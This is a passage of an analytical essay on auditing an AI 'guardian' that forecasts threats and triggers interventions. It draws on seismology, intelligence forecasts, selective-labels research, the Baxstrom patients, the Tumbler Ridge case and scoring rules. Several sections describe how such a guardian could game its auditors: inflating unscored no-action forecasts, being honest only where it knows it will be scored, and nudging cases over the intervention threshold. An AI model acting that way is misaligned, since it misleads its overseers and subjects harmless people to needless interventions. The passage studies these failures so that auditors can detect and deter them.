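| one in a million | about 3 million |

The top row is encouraging because the test needs only 29 untreated cases. The guardian in the thousand-alert example claimed a 10% rate of harm without intervention. If the true rate was 2%, auditors who followed 29 untreated cases would have a 56% chance of seeing no harm and rejecting the claim. But the guardian in that example intervened in every case, so auditors would have no untreated cases to follow.

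In practice the requirements are higher. If the guardian claims a 1% risk and the true risk is 0.5%, it has overstated the risk by a factor of two, but there is only a 22% chance that 299 untreated cases will all end without harm. If one case does end in harm, about 470 are needed. The cases must also be independent, so three hundred members of one online group do not count as three hundred tests if they would all have followed the same leader.

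Direct scoring cannot test a forecast that a harm has a one-in-a-million probability, because nobody will ever observe the three million comparable cases needed. Bostrom's black balls fall in this range.

### Earthquakes

Forecasting an earthquake doesn't stop it, which gives earthquake forecasting a great advantage over a guardian's work. An evacuation changes how many people die but not the earthquake itself, so every earthquake forecast is in effect a no-action forecast that someone can score.

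Even so, seismologists had to learn not to trust a model's success on past earthquakes. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes prospective tests, in which the forecast is made before the earthquakes, from retrospective tests on past data that the modellers may already know. Modellers can compromise by hiding some of the past data from the model, but they may still know what happened and unintentionally build that knowledge into it.

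Serious prospective testing of earthquake forecasts grew out of a working group formed in California in 2001. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes how the scientists divided the state into cells by place, time and magnitude. Using only data from before 2006, each team stated how many earthquakes it expected in every cell between 2006 and 2011. This largely removed the worry that teams had adjusted their models to fit the results. The project became the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which launched an experiment in Italy in August 2009. Researchers sent eighteen forecasts covering five or ten years to a testing centre in Zurich, according to *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010). *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability in China* (Zhang,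 2026) presents preliminary results from a new round.

A guardian's auditors could copy nearly all of this procedure, including the common data, fixed cells, outside testing centre and ban on late entries. They should also expect it to be slow, because forecasts of rare events can be judged only in large numbers. Serafini and colleagues note that shortly before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, the estimated probability of a large earthquake in the area was around 0.1%. The earthquake does not refute that estimate, since events with a 0.1% probability should happen about one time in a thousand.

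Serafini and colleagues compare a forecast of 0.1% per cell with a rival forecast a third as high, over 10,000 cells. The Brier score favours the higher forecast with 95% confidence only if earthquakes occur in more than 12 cells, and the lower one only if they occur in fewer than 2. If the lower forecast is exactly right, earthquakes will occur in 3.3 cells on average, and in fewer than 2 only about 15% of the time. So if a guardian overstated a 0.03% risk threefold, auditors who watched 10,000 cases in which nobody intervened would still have about an 85% chance of missing the error.

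### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied forecasts about people and governments. Fifteen Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had assigned probabilities to their predictions in internal drafts between 2005 and 2011. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the analysts' unit checked whether the predicted events had happened.

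The analysts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of their 1,514 forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for giving every event the same average probability. They were somewhat underconfident, meaning that events they called likely happened even more often than they said. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), collected 3,622 forecasts, many of them too vague to score. The researchers translated words such as "likely" into numbers and could score 2,013 forecasts, which were again well calibrated but underconfident.

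This is the best evidence that a forecast register can work inside a security organisation, but it also shows that such a register tends to contain many forecasts that can't be scored. In the 2014 study, about 16% of the forecasts had no number, and about 20% of those with numbers described the event too loosely for the experts to say clearly whether it had happened. To check whether leaving these forecasts out had made the analysts look more accurate than they were, Mandel and Barnes gave the missing cases middling probabilities or outcomes, and the average score rose only to 0.097.

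Two limits of the study matter most for a guardian. First, the analysts did not intervene in the events they forecast. Mandel and Barnes contrast them with doctors, who may be overconfident but have little reason to question a forecast if the patient recovers. A guardian is in the doctor's position. Second, the study left out conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely", which made up 15% of judgements in the reports. A forecast of what would happen if the guardian did not act is conditional in this way, and its condition is never met in cases where the guardian acts.

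The analysts' scale had no step between 0 and 1 in 10, so we can't tell from the study whether they could distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% one. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct the analysts' underconfidence by moving forecasts toward the ends of the scale, including changing every 1 in 10 to 0. This improved calibration on geopolitical questions, but the same correction would change a guardian's 10% warnings to 0.

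Few agencies have followed the Canadian example. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, say that most intelligence organisations still don't track their accuracy and so don't know what it is. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many people in the American intelligence community resisted measuring accuracy at all and preferred critical review. Some analysts quoted by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, object that when a forecast event doesn't occur, the forecast may have been accurate or inaccurate and "there is no way to tell". They are right about a single forecast, but the Canadian study shows that accuracy can be measured over a large set of forecasts about foreign elections and wars. If a guardian acts on every serious alert, the objection holds however large the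 set, because the guardian's action may be the reason an event didn't occur.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems now forecast ordinary public events about as well as the best human forecasters. The benchmark ForecastBench compares them with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

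Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compares recent machine forecasts with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but the objection is fair, and the Institute concedes that its comparison relies on extrapolation. Metaculus, however, tests bots against people forecasting at the same time and gets much the same result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

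Another criticism, more relevant to guardians, is that part of the skill ForecastBench measures may be knowing when to leave a good estimate alone. Many of its questions come from prediction markets, and entrants are given the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated in August that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. A guardian judging whether a particular man will attack his colleagues has no market price to use.

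Liptay and colleagues studied the systems' errors on 1,417 questions from late 2025, using a frozen copy of the web to keep the answers from leaking in. They excluded one newer model because its training data extended past the events. Their best system had a Brier score of 0.119 and the best single agent 0.130, compared with about 0.2 for always forecasting the average rate. These scores don't measure how the systems would do on rare harms. On events with a 1% chance, a forecaster who always answers "1%" without examining any case scores 0.0099 on average.

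Human experts then read 130 of the best single agent's worst forecasts and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. The main errors were about leaders' incentives and whether they would do what they had announced. When a Nigerian lecturers' union threatened an indefinite strike, the agent put the chance of a strike lasting at least a week at 72%, relying on the union president's warning that there would be "no going back". But he had also said at the same press conference that the union would meet again to decide. The stronger system's forecast was 30%, and the union settled. A guardian that assesses threats would face this problem every day, usually with less background on the person than the press provides on a union.

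Questions about what would happen under a different choice are harder still. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems would improve gradually, and a new benchmark is due within months. To test causal forecasts, the Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and observe both outcomes. This makes it a good test of whether a system understands causal questions, though passing would not show that a guardian understands them outside the game.

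### Does a good record carry over?

The obvious defence of a register is that people routinely trust forecasters on questions that cannot be scored. If a guardian has made 50,000 forecasts that auditors could check, and has been accurate and well calibrated throughout, it seems perverse to ignore that record when the same system uses the same kind of file to make a 10% forecast that they cannot check.

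There is good evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 world events over two years, and found their skill "surprisingly consistent over time". But the forecasters answered the same sort of question throughout, with similar evidence and the same reasons to be accurate. For an AI guardian, the questions, the evidence and the reasons to be accurate can all change between the forecasts that auditors check and the ones they need to trust.

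Suppose the guardian puts the risk that a man will attack someone at 10%, based on a 50% chance that he will buy a weapon and a 20% chance that he will attack if he does. It always waits for the purchase and then sends the police. After a few hundred such cases, auditors can confirm that half of these people do buy weapons, so the guardian's purchase forecasts score very well. But the 20% estimate is never tested, because the police always intervene first. If the true figure is 2%, the risk without intervention was 1%, and the guardian overstated it tenfold.

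The action forecasts are no better as a guide to what happens without action. In the thousand-alert example, even ten years of accurate action forecasts provided no evidence about it.

The guardian also has different incentives for the two kinds of forecast. An accurate forecast about a weapon purchase earns it a good score, while a high no-action forecast justifies an intervention, and perhaps next year's budget, without lowering its score. A capable system would also know which forecasts would be scored, so its honesty on those is weaker evidence of honesty on the others than it would be for a forecaster who couldn't tell.

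The evidence on forecasting rare and novel threats is discouraging. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such risks badly because feedback is slow. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about dangers to humanity, both in the next few years and by 2100. When 38 of the short-run questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on them and their estimates of long-run risk. Knowing who was accurate therefore gave no help in choosing between the optimists and the pessimists, though this doesn't show that the accurate forecasters were wrong about 2100.

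Superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, made the same kind of mistake when they gave a 5% chance to AI solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, which it has since done. People who forecast well by expecting the future to resemble the present will do badly when it doesn't, as would happen if a new kind of weapon appeared.

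Plotters make this problem worse because, unlike the earthquakes CSEP forecasts, they can find out what triggers an alert and avoid it. The guardian's record on last year's plotters, most of whom knew less about it, will then overstate how well it does on this year's.

A good forecasting record deserves substantial weight in common kinds of cases, such as domestic violence threats of a type the guardian has seen thousands of times and sometimes did not intervene in, but very little for a first engineered epidemic. A bad record is informative in both cases, because if a guardian cannot forecast weapon purchases, its record gives no reason to trust its forecasts of attacks.

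### Consistency checks

Auditors can detect some forecasting errors without observing any outcomes. Suppose the guardian puts the chance that a man will attack someone with a gun at 7%, with a bomb at 6%, and with both at 1%. The chance that he will attack with at least one of them must then be 7 + 6 − 1 = 12%. If the register lists 10%, the auditors know on the day of entry that at least one of the four numbers is wrong. They can also check that the risk over 90 days is no lower than the risk over 30, or submit the same file under two different names to see whether the forecast changes.

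Auditors can also check how the guardian's forecasts change over time. A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today, so if the average forecast for everyone the guardian is watching rises predictably during the week, Monday's forecasts are too low or Friday's are too high. The average has to include everyone because the guardian intervenes on the people whose forecasts have risen, so a rise before interventions proves little by itself.

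These checks have some connection with accuracy. Mandel and Barnes cite earlier work in which adjusting sets of related estimates to remove contradictions improved their calibration and their ability to distinguish events that happened from those that didn't. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on about 52,000 questions drawn from news reports, rewarding it according to what had happened. Its long-term predictions also became more consistent. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign in forecasts whose outcomes nobody will see for years.

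A consistency check cannot reveal an exaggeration that runs through all the forecasts. If the bomb figure is changed to 4%, the numbers are consistent: 7 + 4 − 1 = 10. They are still consistent if every figure is divided by ten, since 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1, so arithmetic cannot show which set describes the man.

The rules of probability also do not tie the no-action forecast to the forecasts that auditors can score. Before deciding whether to act, the guardian could state an overall chance of harm, which should equal the average of its action and no-action forecasts, weighted by how likely it is to take each option. But if it always acts on alerts like this one, the no-action forecast has a weight of zero, so any value for it is consistent with the other two forecasts.

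## What can be learned from threats on which no one acted?

Auditors can score a no-action forecast only when nobody intervenes. Even a powerful guardian will leave some alerts and near-alerts alone, and these untreated cases are the only direct evidence of what happens without it. They arise in five main ways:

| Why no one acted | How these cases probably compare with those in which someone did |
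|---|---|
| The forecast fell just below the threshold for acting | Slightly less dangerous |
| A person overruled the alert | Less dangerous, if the person had good reasons |
| The police or the reviewers had no time | Similar if they work in order of arrival, less dangerous if they take the worst cases first |
| A court or a new law ordered a release | Similar, if the order covers a whole group |
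| The case went to a lenient reviewer | Similar to some that a strict reviewer acted on, if chance decides who reviews what |

People may overrule a system very often. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large pilot study in which software suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions.

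### Selective labels

Comparing the number of harms among untreated cases with the forecasts can mislead, because somebody usually chose which cases to leave alone and picked the ones that looked safe. Computer scientists call this the problem of selective labels, because an outcome (the "label") is available only if an earlier decision allowed it to happen.

The standard example is bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues pointed out in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) that if the judge jails a defendant, we never learn whether he would have returned to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues had the same problem when they compared judges with an algorithm in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), because nobody can observe the crimes that jailed defendants would have committed if released.

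Suppose that judges release a man with a long criminal record only when his employer and his mother come to court to vouch for him. The men released this way may rarely abscond. A program trained on the court files, which don't mention the mother, would predict that men with long records rarely abscond, and would recommend releasing even those who have nobody to vouch for them.

Medical researchers have known about a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients receive the definitive diagnostic test.

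Suppose human reviewers overruled 200 of the thousand alerts with a 10% forecast, and 2 of those 200 ended in harm. That is a rate of 1%, a tenth of the forecast. The guardian's forecast could still be right overall, because the reviewers may have recognised harmless people from details missing from its files. But for its total of 100 harms to be right, the other 800 alerts would have had to lead to 98 harms without intervention, a rate of about 12%. The reviewers would then have picked out people only one twelfth as dangerous as the rest, and auditors can ask whether they could plausibly judge strangers that accurately.

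The reviewers may also be bad at judging which alerts to overrule. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops methods to measure whether people who override an algorithm add useful private information or bring back human biases and mistakes. If reviewers overrule alerts more or less at random, the overruled alerts are a fair sample of all alerts, so poor judgement gives the auditors better evidence. If reviewers are consistently wrong, the overruled alerts could even be the more dangerous ones. This is a real possibility, since *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, in Courthouse News, reports Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct.

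### Bounding the unseen outcomes

Auditors who don't want to guess how good the reviewers were can calculate a range instead. In the example, the 800 unseen outcomes could include from 0 to 800 harms, so without further assumptions the no-action rate for all thousand alerts lies between 0.2% and 80.2%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

Suppose the auditors assume that the 800 were between one and five times as dangerous as the overruled alerts. The range is then 1% to 4.2%, and the forecast of 10% looks far too high. If they allow a factor of up to fifteen, the range extends to 12.2% and includes the forecast. The conclusion therefore depends on the factor they choose, but both sides can see that assumption and argue about it.

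These figures are based on an exact rate of 1%, but two harms in 200 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. At that rate, even a factor of five would allow 15% overall. The auditors would need more untreated cases before they could reject the guardian's forecast.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two stronger assumptions needed for an exact estimate. The first is that among cases with the same recorded characteristics, those left alone are no safer than the others. This fails whenever a judge or reviewer notices something relevant that the file leaves out, and the paper then offers only ranges. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being left alone. A guardian that acts on every alert above a fixed threshold violates this assumption for those alerts, however much data it collects.

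Where the range is too wide, more follow-up may narrow it. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates how much observing each additional outcome would reduce uncertainty about rare, severe losses, and ranks the possible observations by this reduction per unit of cost. Auditors with a small budget could use such a ranking to decide which untreated people to trace first.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

If reviewers receive cases at random, auditors can learn a lot from differences in how strict the reviewers are. Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences to compare human decisions with an algorithm's without guessing at missing outcomes.

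Their method tests the guardian's forecasts against a strict reviewer's judgement. Suppose that a lenient reviewer acts on 10 of every 100 alerts and leaves 90 alone, while the strict reviewer acts on 30 and leaves 70 alone. The auditors take the lenient reviewer's 90 untreated cases and remove the 20 that the guardian forecast as most dangerous, as if someone had acted on those too. They then compare the number of harms among the remaining 70 with the number among the strict reviewer's 70, using only outcomes that were actually observed. Both selections leave out 30 cases in every 100, so if the first contains fewer harms, the guardian's forecasts are better than the strict reviewer's judgement at picking out dangerous people.

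The comparison gives no information about the 10 cases on which even the lenient reviewer acted, which probably include the guardian's most alarming alerts. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) notes that methods of this kind cannot supply the missing truth about patients whose recovery nobody observes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling such gaps with the experts' own decisions where they consistently agree. This may be sensible for training a model if the agreement comes from expertise. In an audit, it would assume what the audit is supposed to test, particularly if the reviewers all agreed because they had read the same frightening forecast.

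Differences in strictness can also show whether the intervention does any good. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses them to study involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation, which resembles a guardian's work more closely than bail does. In Pennsylvania, an emergency physician who judges that someone's mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others can have them held for up to five days. The study covers 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, between June 2014 and the end of 2023. Physicians hospitalised 78% of these people.

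In a simple comparison, the people the physicians held and those they released did not differ significantly in deaths by suicide or overdose, or in charges for violent crime. This could mean that hospitalisation has no effect, or that the physicians held the most dangerous people and holding them reduced the danger to about the level of the rest.

To separate these possibilities, Emanuel and colleagues used the way emergency departments assign patients. A physician who finishes a case takes the most urgent one waiting, so whether a patient gets a strict or a lenient physician is largely luck. Among 424 physicians, those near the lenient end hospitalised 64% of their patients and those near the strict end 93%. The researchers compared patients who arrived at the same hospital during the same kind of shift.

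Of every 100 patients, a strict physician hospitalises about 29 whom a lenient one would release. Both physicians treat the other 71 the same way. If the strict physician's patients come to more harm, the extra harm must come from those 29, and dividing the difference by 0.29 gives the average effect of hospitalising them.

For these "judgment call" patients, hospitalisation raised the share charged with a violent crime within three months from 3.3% to 5.9%, and the share who died by suicide or overdose from 1.1% to 2.1%. Among all 100 patients, the first increase amounts to only about 0.75 extra patients charged, so detecting it took thousands of cases.

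With r0 at 3.3% and r1 at 5.9%, the formula for the probability of necessity gives a range of 0% to 3.5%. So among the judgment-call patients whom physicians hospitalised and nobody charged, at most about one in 28 avoided a charge because of the hospitalisation. A physician who counted every hospitalised patient without a charge as a success would have seen a success rate of 94%.

Lost work and housing may explain part of the damage. In the quarter after the evaluation, hospitalisation reduced earnings by $1,128, or 19% of what employed patients had earned before. It also raised homeless shelter use in the following month by 1.5 percentage points among people who had not used a shelter in the past year.

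The result depends on several assumptions. Chance must determine which physician a patient gets. The data support this, because patients' recorded characteristics helped to predict who would be hospitalised but not how strict their physician would be. Strict physicians must generally hold the people whom lenient ones would hold. The physician must also affect the outcome only through the decision to hospitalise. Nobody can test this last assumption. It is plausible here because other doctors take over on the ward, but if lenient physicians were also better at calming the people they release, hospitalisation would look worse than it is.

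Even if all the assumptions hold, the finding applies only to the judgment calls, an estimated 43% of the people evaluated. In a companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”*, the researchers warn against concluding that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good. People whom every physician would hospitalise might benefit greatly. The county also hospitalises an unusually high share of the people it evaluates, so its judgment calls may be milder cases than those elsewhere.

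A guardian's operator could make the same kind of study possible at little cost. The operator would need to give several human reviewers real power to overrule alerts, assign cases to them at random, and record each reviewer's decisions. A guardian that makes every decision itself cannot provide this evidence, because identical copies of one model do not differ in strictness.

### Cases near the threshold

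Even a guardian working alone usually has a threshold for acting. If it acts whenever it forecasts at least a 5% chance of harm without intervention, it treats a man at 5.1% very differently from a man at 4.9%, although it rates them as almost equally dangerous. Auditors can compare how often harm follows on each side of the threshold. If harm follows in 4% of the cases just below it and 1% of those just above, acting probably prevents about three harms per 100 interventions at that level of risk.

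The cases just below the threshold for intervention also test the guardian's forecasts. A harm rate of 4% in these cases would be close to what the guardian predicted. A rate of 0.5% would mean that it overestimated the risk about tenfold near the threshold.

The comparison works only if nothing except the intervention changes at the threshold and the guardian doesn't steer cases across it. A guardian inclined to act can report 5.1% instead of 4.9%. Auditors should therefore look for a shortage of forecasts just below the threshold and a surplus just above it.

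These comparisons also need many cases. An 80% chance of detecting that action cuts the rate of harm from 5% to 2.5% would require about 900 alerts on each side of the line, all close to it. If the threat were severe enough that the guardian acted at a risk of 0.01%, detecting that action halved the risk would require about 470,000 on each side. And a comparison at 5% provides little evidence about a man at 60%, for whom the guardian always intervenes.

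### A guardian that learns from its own decisions

Selective labels do more damage when a model is retrained on the outcomes that its own decisions allowed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies models that both change the population's behaviour and determine which outcomes are observed. For example, loan applicants change their finances or what they write on their forms to satisfy a lender's model, and only the applicants it approves get a chance to repay.

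Their simplest example shows how badly retraining can go even when nobody changes their behaviour. Everyone in two groups of applicants would repay, but the model has a single adjustable number, so raising its estimate that one group will repay lowers its estimate for the other. At first it approves only the smaller group, a tenth of all applicants. Because they all repay, retraining on these results pushes the estimate for that group to its maximum, and the model then predicts that the other nine tenths would default. Retraining on everyone's outcomes would have removed the preference entirely.

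A guardian could make the same mistake about a harmless online group. If it acted against every member and learned only from the people it left alone, its data would never show that the members were harmless, and its suspicion of the group could grow with each round of training.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each unseen outcome a range of probabilities and training the model against the worst case within those ranges. They prove that the result of a round of retraining then stays within a bounded distance of the result that complete data would have given. The bound is tighter when fewer outcomes are missing and the ranges are narrower. In their lending experiments, the method performed nearly as well as a model trained on every outcome.

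Older outcomes can help narrow the ranges if the link between a person's characteristics and behaviour doesn't shift much when the model changes. That assumption seems reasonable for most borrowers, but much less so for plotters, who change their methods to avoid alerts. Someone other than the guardian must set the ranges, because an overconfident guardian would make them too narrow.

### The Baxstrom patients

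Court rulings occasionally create more untreated cases than any auditor could arrange. Johnnie Baxstrom's prison sentence in New York ended in 1961, but the state kept him in a secure hospital for mentally ill prisoners. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that this had denied him equal protection of the law. New York then moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary mental hospitals. Two psychiatrists had certified each patient as mentally ill and dangerous.

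Henry Steadman, Joseph Cocozza and others followed the patients afterward. According to *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972), about half were in ordinary mental hospitals four years later, 27% were living in the community, 14% had died, and only 3% were in prison or a secure hospital. *Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* found that the authorities had sent 26 of the 967 back to secure hospitals by 1970.

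Looking back in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* (2000), Steadman put the error at about four patients who were not assaultive for every one who was. He added that others had "sometimes heatedly contested" this conclusion.

The main strength of this evidence is that the ruling applied to these patients whatever the psychiatrists thought of them individually, so the hospitals could not move only those who seemed safe. But an ordinary mental hospital is still an intervention, and its staff reintroduced selection by deciding who could go home. The patients were also middle-aged by then and had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, so their behaviour after 1966 is weak evidence of what they would have done if the state had released them when they were young.

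The researchers looked more closely at 98 patients who did go home. Fourteen of them behaved violently. Of the 36 who were under 50 and had more serious criminal histories, 11 were violent (31%), compared with 3 of the other 62 (5%). Holding all 36 would have prevented violence by up to 11 people, but it would also have detained 25 who were not violent.

The psychiatrists had given both groups the same label, "dangerous". They stated no probabilities, so we can't tell whether their forecasts were badly calibrated. A psychiatrist who meant "there is a one-in-five chance that this patient will assault someone" would have been about right.

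### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after flagging conversations about violence. It judged that the case fell below its threshold for a referral and did not warn the police. Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that on February 10, 2026, the user, who was 18, killed eight people and wounded several others. The attack included a mass shooting at the local secondary school.

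OpenAI then changed its policy and published its more flexible referral criteria in April, but political and legal pressure continued. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September for failing to warn the police. The article presents the lawsuit as evidence that promised reforms never came, despite public apologies from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That same week, the province's attorney general said she had asked the federal government to change the criminal law to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026). The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that by the end of October, OpenAI was fighting an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to produce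 documents about the case.

A missed threat comes to light after someone acts on it. In this case, eight people died, investigators found the conversations, and the public learned that OpenAI could have reported them. No comparable process reveals the unreported cases in which no one was harmed. If another user wrote equally alarming things in June 2025, lost the account and never acted on them, no journalist will write about it. The public therefore can't tell how often the threshold worked, only that it failed once.

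Emanuel and colleagues describe a similar event in Pittsburgh, where a man opened fire at a psychiatric hospital in 2012. Doctors had previously hospitalised him against his will, and medical staff were considering him for another evaluation. Emanuel and colleagues have no doubt that the shooting influenced physicians' later decisions in judgment-call cases. Only a study of thousands of patients revealed that the extra hospitalisations in such cases were, on average, doing harm. OpenAI's lower threshold may be right, but a single attack is poor evidence for it.

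To judge the old threshold, one would need to know how many accounts OpenAI reviewed for possible violence in a fixed period and then banned but did not report, sorted by how close they came to a referral. One would also need to know how many of those users went on to seriously hurt someone. If the Tumbler Ridge account was one of 50 similar cases, the risk was around 2%, and failing to report them looks reckless. If it was one of 20,000, the risk was around 0.005%, and to catch this user, OpenAI would also have had to report 19,999 others to the police.

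One attack allows only a rough estimate of the risk. If there were 1,000 similar accounts, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. OpenAI would also have to choose the period and the criteria for similarity without looking at the outcomes, since a count designed around a known attack will overstate the danger. Because a ban is itself an intervention, the result would be the risk after a ban. It would not show that a police visit would have stopped the attack.

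The follow-up would have to be long, because the attack came about eight months after the ban. A forecast register with a 90-day deadline would have recorded this case as "no harm". The follow-up would also have to cover every account in the denominator, because OpenAI may never hear about a former user who beats up his brother. Hospitals can count the cases they miss much more easily. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation of a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. The evaluators could count the missed cases because hospital records show who had sepsis whether or not the program raised an alert.

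Allegheny County comes close to this for violence and suicide. It links psychiatric evaluations with court records and autopsy reports, using names, birth dates and social security numbers. Chatbot users may give false names and live in any country, so many would be impossible to trace. Asking the police to look them up would amount to reporting them, which would defeat the purpose. An independent body with access to court and death records could do the matching instead and publish only the totals.

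Some of the accounts that OpenAI left unreported before the attack would qualify for a referral under its new policy. If reviewers who don't know the outcomes sorted the old cases by the new criteria, auditors could compare the rate of harm among those earlier users with the rate among similar users whom OpenAI has since reported. The comparison would be imperfect, because publicity about the case may have made dangerous users more careful about what they type. It also depends on keeping the old files. OpenAI will now refer such users to the police, and each time it lowers the threshold further, there will be fewer unreported cases for checking whether the change was necessary.

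## Should the guardian hold back in some cases chosen at random?

The untreated cases described so far arise by accident and are rarest among the most serious alerts. A guardian can also create them deliberately, by giving every alert a known chance, say 5%, of receiving no intervention.

Chance alone picks the alerts on which the guardian holds back, so they are on average as dangerous as the rest, and the problem of selective labels disappears. The lottery can also give the guardian a reason, which it otherwise lacks, to state its real forecast of what would happen if it did not act.

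### Why exaggeration pays

If the guardian always acts on an exaggerated no-action forecast, the exaggeration is never penalized and can even improve the guardian's score. Suppose the operator acts whenever the no-action forecast is at least 10%, and the auditors apply the Brier score, where lower is better, to whichever forecast they can check. A man has a 5% risk of attacking someone if left alone and a 1% risk if the police visit him. If the guardian reports both risks honestly, the police stay away, and its expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If it raises the no-action forecast to 10%, the police visit, the auditors can score only the action forecast, and the expected score is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about four fifths lower.

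The guardian gains because outcomes after a visit are easier to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who finds the traffic on one road hard to predict, so announces a terrible jam there. Drivers switch to a more predictable road, where the forecaster predicts traffic well, and nobody discovers that the jam was invented.

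Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in 2010. They showed that if a decision-maker uses the forecasts to pick an option by a fixed rule, with no element of chance, no scoring rule can ensure that being honest about every option always has a better expected score than any other forecast. A flat fee would remove any reason for the forecaster to lie, but it would not reward honesty.

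A year later, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result to markets where many forecasters revise a shared forecast before someone makes a decision. They proved that a scoring rule can strictly reward honesty if and only if every option always has some chance of being chosen.

In a simple version of the proof, two guardians agree that the risk with action is 2%, but one believes the risk without action is 10% and the other believes it is 40%. Either report leads to a police visit, so the score can depend only on the number reported and what happens after the visit. The guardians agree about what happens after the visit, so they expect the same score as each other for any given report. If reporting 10% is better for the first guardian, it is also better for the second, which then has a reason to lie. No scoring formula can prevent this while the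 chance of no action is zero.

There are exceptions for a single forecaster, but they are of little use. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) proved in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that if a forecast rules out some option, another forecast arbitrarily close to it gives every option some chance. They doubt that anyone could exploit this in practice.

### Weighting the withheld cases

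The remedy in the 2011 paper is to divide each score by the probability of the choice that was made. If the guardian holds back with probability 5%, a withheld case counts 1 / 0.05 = 20 times. A case in which it acts counts 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05 times. On average the probabilities cancel:

0.05 × 20 × (no-action score) + 0.95 × (1 / 0.95) × (action score) = no-action score + action score

The guardian's expected total penalty is therefore the same as if the auditors could observe both outcomes of every alert. For the man with the 5% risk, an honest guardian's expected penalty is 0.0475 + 0.0099 = 0.0574, whatever the operator decides. Stating 10% adds 0.05² = 0.0025, and sending the police no longer lowers the penalty. In their 2014 paper, Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question might be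 marked, and those less likely to be marked count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

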